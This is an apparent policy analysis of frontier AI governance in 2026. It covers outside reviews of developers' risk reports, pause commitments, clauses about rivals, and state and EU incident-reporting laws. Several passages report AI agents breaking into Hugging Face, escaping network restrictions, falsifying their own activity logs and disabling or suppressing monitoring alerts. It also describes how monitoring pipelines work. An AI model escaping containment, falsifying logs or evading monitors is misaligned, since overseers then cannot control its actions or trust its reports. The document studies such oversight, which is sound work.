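Companies still make the final decision about their own models, but outsiders increasingly check their reasoning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own assessments, under terms that varied considerably.

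METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days and see its reasoning. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Such an evaluation can catch a weak argument, but an outsider who depends on the company's own scores will have trouble noticing a test that the company never ran.

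A reviewer can also agree with a verdict but reject the argument for it. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey on how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

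METR's October review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models improve, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

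The reviewers could not confirm that Anthropic would have noticed if the risk had been higher. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

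Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, it announced that a group of six METR staff were getting nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the group's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In November, METR published two documents from a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Under the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI used for Astra, that finding would have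 been enough for Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that greater access did not remove uncertainty about the evidence. Much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to accelerate AI research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgment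 of much of the evidence behind its verdict.

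## What must happen when a threshold is crossed

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer may have to add safeguards, protect the model's weights from theft, stop work, or argue in writing that the remaining risk is low. Company policies mix firm promises with goals, and most of the promises have exceptions.

### Safeguards, security and halts

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level for biology or cybersecurity needs tighter security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Staff must list the ways a user could cause severe harm and explain what would prevent each one. They can argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Suitable evidence includes how fast OpenAI fixes a new jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals) and how many accounts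 a test attacker can open unnoticed. A model at High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model at High for automated AI research needs only the tighter security.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not define that standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

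Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known weapons. These include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. For models that could help people make new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to a wider range of uses. But it recommends stronger protections for the industry, including security at roughly the fourth level of a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation.

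The difference is larger for automated research. Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, AI that searches records of all critical development work for problems, and an outside review of its risk report. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

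Google DeepMind relies on written arguments too. It reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

| Consequence | Developer and trigger | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | OpenAI, High in biology or cybersecurity | Required, but adjustable if a rival is careless |
| Halt to development | OpenAI, Critical | Required until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard |
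| ASL-3 protections or better | Anthropic, known and new weapons | Promised, without a guarantee that they will work |
| Security near RAND's fourth level | Anthropic, new weapons and automated research | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic does not commit to it alone |
| Targets in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic, no single trigger | Public goals, "not hard commitments" |
| Risk report every three to six months | Anthropic, no trigger needed | Promised |

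The wording of a plan doesn't always show how firm it is. Anthropic introduces its plans for automated research with "We will", but describes the table listing them as an overview of plans set out more fully in the Roadmap and elsewhere. Some of these plans may therefore be goals that Anthropic can miss, as long as it reports the failure.

### Who can overrule the policy

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but it can only make recommendations. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, with or without the group's involvement, and can accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse that decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the person who would have to explain an expensive halt to investors can also relax the rule that requires it, unless the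 board objects.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, except in the marginal-risk cases that need both bodies' approval. The board must approve any change to the policy itself. However, much of the policy now depends on whether an argument is strong enough, and the two executives can usually decide that without amending the policy. At least 200 employees must see the full risk report, which makes a weak argument harder to hide inside the company.

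Internal checks also depend on who does the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Clauses about rivals

All three leading developers say that their rivals' behaviour affects what they will do or what their safeguards can achieve. When Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own risk whatever others did, it added three narrower commitments:

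- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *All competitors at that level are careful.* If there is strong evidence of this, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does.
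- *A competitor has a much better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation that led it to rewrite the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. The condition that all competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of proving it was careful, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33% (0.8^5).

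OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but the framework does not require an announcement at that step.

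Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

The clauses differ most when there is no good evidence about what competitors are doing. OpenAI then has to keep its safeguards, because it can relax them only with firm evidence that a competitor is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, since it has to match its competitors only if there is strong evidence that they are careful.

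The case for such clauses is that a company that stops alone loses customers, revenue and perhaps researchers to the companies that carry on. OpenAI argued in November that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The objection is that the least careful developer then sets the standard, because one company with weak filters gives all the others a reason to weaken theirs.

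### An invented example with two companies

Suppose two companies, Elm and Fir, have equally dangerous new models. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or go ahead now. The table gives invented annual profits in billions of dollars, followed by an invented chance of a catastrophe that year.

| | Fir waits | Fir goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm waits** | Elm 3, Fir 3; risk 1% | Elm 0, Fir 4; risk 4% |
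| **Elm goes ahead** | Elm 4, Fir 0; risk 4% | Elm 1, Fir 1; risk 6% |

Elm earns $1 billion more by going ahead, whatever Fir does, and the same is true for Fir. If both companies follow their own interests and go ahead, each earns $1 billion instead of $3 billion, and the risk is 6% instead of 1%.

If Elm promises to wait no matter what, Fir can earn 4 billion by going ahead and only 3 billion by waiting. Fir goes ahead, and the risk is 4%.

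Now suppose Elm promises to wait only if Fir does. If Fir believes this and knows that Elm can see what it is doing, Fir has to choose between 3 billion if both wait and 1 billion if both go ahead. If Fir cares about profit, it will wait, and the risk falls to 1%. The best argument for clauses about rivals is that they can make caution profitable for the other company.

But Fir may not respond, because its managers may doubt the promise or want to be first whatever the risk. Elm's clause then lets Elm proceed too, and the risk is 6%, compared with 4% if Elm had waited anyway. The objection is right in this case, because Fir has set the standard for both companies. A clause like OpenAI's would limit the damage, since Elm would have to stay safer than Fir.

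Which promise is better for the public depends on how likely Fir is to respond. If that chance is *q*, the conditional promise leads to an average risk of

(*q* × 1%) + ((1 − *q*) × 6%) = 6% − (*q* × 5%).

This is below 4% when *q* is above 0.4, so with these numbers the clause is better for the public only if Fir is more than 40% likely to respond.

The result also depends on the 4% risk when one company waits alone. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause can make the world less safe, 4% may be too low. If the risk were 7%, an unconditional promise would be worse for the public than no promise. Nobody has a good estimate of how a lone pause affects safety, although the argument for abandoning unconditional promises depends on it.

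### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 while its rivals carried on. The first pause followed a July incident in which agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start of that pause to late July. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

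No capability threshold triggered this pause, so it fell outside the if-then promises to halt that METR describes. OpenAI's models had already done something dangerous, and their containment had failed. By pausing, OpenAI went further than its Preparedness Framework, which says only that the company will review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It applied its strictest security requirements to Astra, kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused, and allowed other training and testing of the model to continue where they met the new requirements. Those requirements may be the specified standard that its framework requires before development continues, but OpenAI did not say so, and it had not updated the framework as it had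 said it expected to. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company followed its rule or made an exception.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model did and the reasoning available to them. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is false.

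OpenAI estimates that monitoring models takes roughly 20% as much computing as running them. If a set of models needs 10,000 chips to run, monitoring them would take about 2,000 more. The extra computing is a large and continuing expense that a rival could avoid by monitoring less.

The new safeguards failed within five weeks of the announcement. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). That is longer than the two 30-minute periods combined, but those periods begin only when the monitoring system flags something.

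OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong, so the safety case no longer justified continuing the run. OpenAI said it would resume only after it had confirmed the fix and run more simulated attacks on the system. The pause ended on 1 October.

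Three days earlier, OpenAI had published guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The details appear in an account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- The documentation covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
- Another member of staff writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond.
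- Senior reviewers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan for pausing all affected runs.
- After investigating a serious incident, OpenAI publishes its findings.

The vetoes would be a substantial change, because OpenAI's advisory group cannot block anything under the Preparedness Framework. The guidelines also make safety part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected them to change.

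日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the order, and in September OpenAI first had to notice the problem and decide to act. OpenAI now also stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

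These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes slow down even when its rivals don't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because, it said, its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month in total, and the company chose what to stop and when to start again. They are weak evidence about whether a developer would wait alone for a year, or would stop because a model had crossed a capability threshold, before anything had gone wrong.

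### Laws that enforce a developer's own promises

OpenAI's pauses were voluntary. California's SB 53 could make some voluntary promises binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. In that framework, the developer must explain how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are adequate. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk or specify which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

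Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must set criteria for acceptable systemic risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Developers write their own criteria, so a company can set lenient ones, but it must still conclude that the risk is acceptable and defend that conclusion to the EU's AI Office. In California, a company could follow a vague framework exactly without ever concluding that the risk is acceptable.

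The Californian approach gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises to pause a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert but takes 45 has broken its framework. Another that promises a "timely" response and takes three hours is less safe, but a court would find it much harder to rule that it broke its promise.

California's maximum fine is a million dollars, which a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in about every 26 minutes. The fine alone therefore gives such a company little reason to write vague promises. Bad publicity, or the use of a proven breach in another lawsuit, could cost it much more.

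Some evidence fits this incentive. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. It announced its 30-minute alert target and its plans for vetoes in posts on its website. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in a separate document. The company introduced the Roadmap's non-binding goals in its February 2026 rewrite, less than two months after the law took effect.

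But companies were already loosening their promises before California passed SB 53 in September 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some specific requirements for safeguards with broader descriptions of what they should achieve. In May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much, and that people were more likely to get around the safeguards with a widely shared jailbreak. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025. Competition and practical difficulty could be enough to explain these changes, and the later ones too.

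The European rules may also give California more to enforce. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves both regimes, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. SB 53 does not require this commitment, but California can presumably hold OpenAI to it now that the company has published it in its framework.

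OpenAI's planned framework for safety cases should help show whether the company responds to the incentive to promise less. The state could fine OpenAI for ignoring the vetoes and automatic pauses if they are in the framework it publishes for California, but probably not if they are in a separate policy.

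## Reporting, audits and compliance with several regimes at once

A state can hold a developer to its own framework only if officials know what the developer did. They depend on documents the developer publishes, reports it sends them, employees who speak up and, in Illinois from 2028, independent auditors.

The table shows these duties for large developers. It draws on AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the bill that amended the RAISE Act) and METR's summary of all four regimes. The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft, a technology reseller that summarizes state laws. Most of the EU entries are commitments in the Code of Practice, which bind only its signatories, but the fines come from the AI Act.

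| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public; yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days | As California, but "in detail" | Public; yearly update | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only where managing risk requires it |
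| Report on each new model | Public, no later than release | As California | As California | Sent to the AI Office before release; public summary only where managing risk requires it |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Periodic summaries to the state | No separate summary |
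| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | As New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years and a share of the office's costs | Statement every year and a share of the costs | Notice of each covered model |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part | As California | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluators for most new models |
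| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage severe risks; anonymous internal channel | No provision | As California, plus wider protection for reporting violations | No retaliation; EU whistleblowing law also applies |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

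Europe's maximum penalty for a company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars is 600 million dollars, which is 200 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers. Birch, the invented start-up with $100 million in revenue, would have to report incidents in both states, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. An attorney general would have to use another law to penalize it.

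### Who gets to read what

Developers disclose more to the public under American state laws and more to the regulator in the EU. Anyone can read the framework a developer publishes under California law, except for the redacted parts. The EU's AI Office receives a fuller account of each model, including its architecture and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, but most of that account can stay private.

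California and New York let a developer redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

New York requires slightly more than California. Both states require a framework covering the same topics, but California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one, while New York requires that description "in detail". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nonetheless calls the required frameworks identical. A developer can write one framework to New York's standard and use it in both states.

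California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's emergency office must give the legislature anonymized totals every year from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same starting a year later. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has reported nothing because nothing happened or because it ignored the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that oversees the subject, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

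### When the clock starts

The two deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first.

Suppose an engineer finds strong signs on a Monday that a model escaped its controls and injured someone, and the company's investigators confirm it on Friday of the following week. New York would require a report by Thursday of the first week. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, California would require one within 15 days of the confirmation, which is 26 days after the engineer's find. A developer could therefore delay its Californian report by investigating slowly, which New York's wording is meant to prevent.

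The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report on its causes within 60 days of resolving it. A first report after two days will often be wrong, so later reports matter more for learning what happened. California and New York allow a developer to amend its report but don't require a final one.

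### What an audit checks

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as what sets the state's law apart. The developer hires the auditor, who must know frontier AI safety, have no financial interest in the company and receive a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any serious departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to post a summary and a version of the report without sensitive details online.

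The audit covers procedure. Suppose a framework commits the developer to running a certain biology test before every release, but the result depends so much on luck that it reveals nothing about danger. If the developer ran the test every time and published the results, the auditor could find full compliance. The outside evaluators in the EU Code test the model itself, with recommended access of at least 20 business days. They might find the danger, but it isn't their job to check whether the developer kept its other promises. A developer can also skip the outside evaluation for a new model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older one.

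Audit requirements have been hard to pass into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SB 53 gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. New York's law lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

Because SB 53 does not require audits, California relies on tips to find violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more hopeful, describing SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The text of the statute is closer to the advocacy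 group's description. The state's emergency office reviews what developers send it, but the law does not authorize it to inspect laboratories or test models.

California therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. The law protects employees who assess or manage severe risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

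New York's law has no section protecting whistleblowers, so employees there would have to rely on general employment law. Illinois goes further than California in one respect, because its law bars retaliation for disclosing a violation in good faith but doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR thinks the law may therefore protect an employee who goes to the press.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

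The first large test of these reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

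California's law recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

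OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries, and five datasets fall far short of a billion dollars in property damage. That rules out the first three. According to Mission Local, a deputy director of the emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the result partly to the law's exclusion of the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. An independent report by METR and Redwood Research, published in late August after the hearing, found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception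 of the developer, which the evaluation wasn't designed to elicit. California would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute.

The table applies each regime to the incident. It counts from 21 July, the latest date on which OpenAI can have discovered its role.

| Regime | In force at the time? | Did the incident qualify? | Deadline if it did |
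|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No, according to the state; arguable under the fourth definition | 5 August |
| New York | No | Same definition as California | 24 July |
| Illinois | No | Nearly the same definition | 24 July |
| EU Code | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 26 July |

New York's much shorter deadline would have made no difference if officials there had read the definition as California's officials did, because no deadline starts unless the definition is met.

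Under EU rules, the answer depends on which models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that no model on the EU market was involved. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say whether these included the AI Office.

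OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. If that activity had been a reportable incident, a rule based on reasonable belief could have required a report weeks before the break-in.

A month after the disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such a rule would have covered the test in which the Hugging Face incident began.

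### California's lawsuit

Attorneys general were able to act without SB 53. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

The suit rests on two much older parts of Californian law, neither of which requires 50 casualties. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI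 over hacking risks*).

The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published technical report, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has since added.

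If the figure of 80 is right, it is strong evidence that SB 53's definition is too narrow for its purpose. The legislature wanted to learn about emerging dangers early, but the state had to open an investigation just to get a count.

The state is asking for civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

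80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

less than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A court could arrive at a far larger number by counting misled customers instead. At 100,000 customers, each defendant would owe 250 million dollars. The other remedies may matter more: Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and wants a judge to order it to change how it works. SB 53 provides only for fines.

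Another episode in the complaint fits SB 53 better than the break-in does. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because OpenAI was using these agents for work, the exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply. Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the episode would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't see whether OpenAI filed one.

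### Separate documents for the law

Developers with duties under several regimes have mostly written a document for regulators and kept their own policy alongside it. OpenAI has at least four relevant documents, whose roles can be inferred from its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

| OpenAI document | Public? | Legal role |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Yes | Company policy |
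| Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | The framework that California requires OpenAI to follow |
| Safety and Security Framework | In summary | The framework that OpenAI must implement as a signatory of the EU Code |
| AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Described only in outline | Internal procedure for deciding what to report |

The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of the European document.

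California, the EU and OpenAI define severe harm differently, so a single policy would have to use all three definitions or choose the broadest. OpenAI avoids this by keeping its Preparedness Framework separate from its legally binding policy. It explains that the framework can then use its own definitions and ignore the legal compute thresholds. OpenAI can presumably also revise the framework without publishing a justification within 30 days, as California requires for the binding policy. Anthropic similarly divides its material between its Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

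Having separate documents makes it harder to tell what a company has to do. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level. Its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that binds it, doesn't call for a halt at its own top level for cybersecurity, "Tier 3". Under that framework, OpenAI may approve a model's continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. A prosecutor could argue that this implies a halt when the risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI could answer that it never made that promise in the binding document.

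The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI will report incidents "within the required deadlines", so readers have to look up the deadlines in each law. The incident response plan defines incidents more broadly than the laws do, and staff check separately whether an incident meets a legal definition.

The voluntary policies still have some legal force. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company says it follows a policy and doesn't, the state can take legal action over the statement even though it can't enforce the policy. In its lawsuit, California similarly accuses OpenAI of flouting its own policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards.

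A developer could make its commitments much clearer with one page that lists each promise, the document it appears in and who can enforce it. When OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the document applies the relevant parts of the older policy, but it did not list which of the older promises the new document includes.

### Who signed the EU Code, and what has followed

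METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's chapter on safety and security. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

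Refusing to sign the Code of Practice doesn't release Meta from the EU AI Act. If it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must still assess and reduce the risk, and convince the Commission that its own method is adequate. Signatories can point to the Code instead, which leaves them less freedom, but they know roughly what the regulator will ask.

According to Martino Lena, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. There is little public evidence yet of how it uses these powers. In November, she drew her examples of questionable safety decisions from the companies' public documents and statements, not from anything the Office had uncovered. She also reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

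Her main criticism is that the Office can ask for a justification but has little say over what counts as a good one, because the Code leaves developers to decide which of their choices are worth explaining. That weakness would remain even if the Office used its powers often. Fining a developer for a missing document is straightforward, but to fine one for a poor argument, the Office needs a view of what a good argument looks like.

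### Whether one developer can satisfy every regime

For most of these duties, a developer can follow the strictest rule and satisfy the others. It can write its framework in the detail New York requires, keep records for as long as Illinois requires, and register wherever it has to. Law firms disagree about how much burden remains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's version another unique state standard, largely because of its 72-hour reporting deadline. A report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, so the first view seems closer to right for a company that can report quickly.

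Incident reporting across the Atlantic is less simple, because no regime is the strictest for every event.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A model escapes control and one person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| A model disables a regional power grid for a day; nobody is hurt and nothing breaks | No report | No report | 2 days |
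| A model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but does no harm | 15 days | 72 hours | Probably no report |

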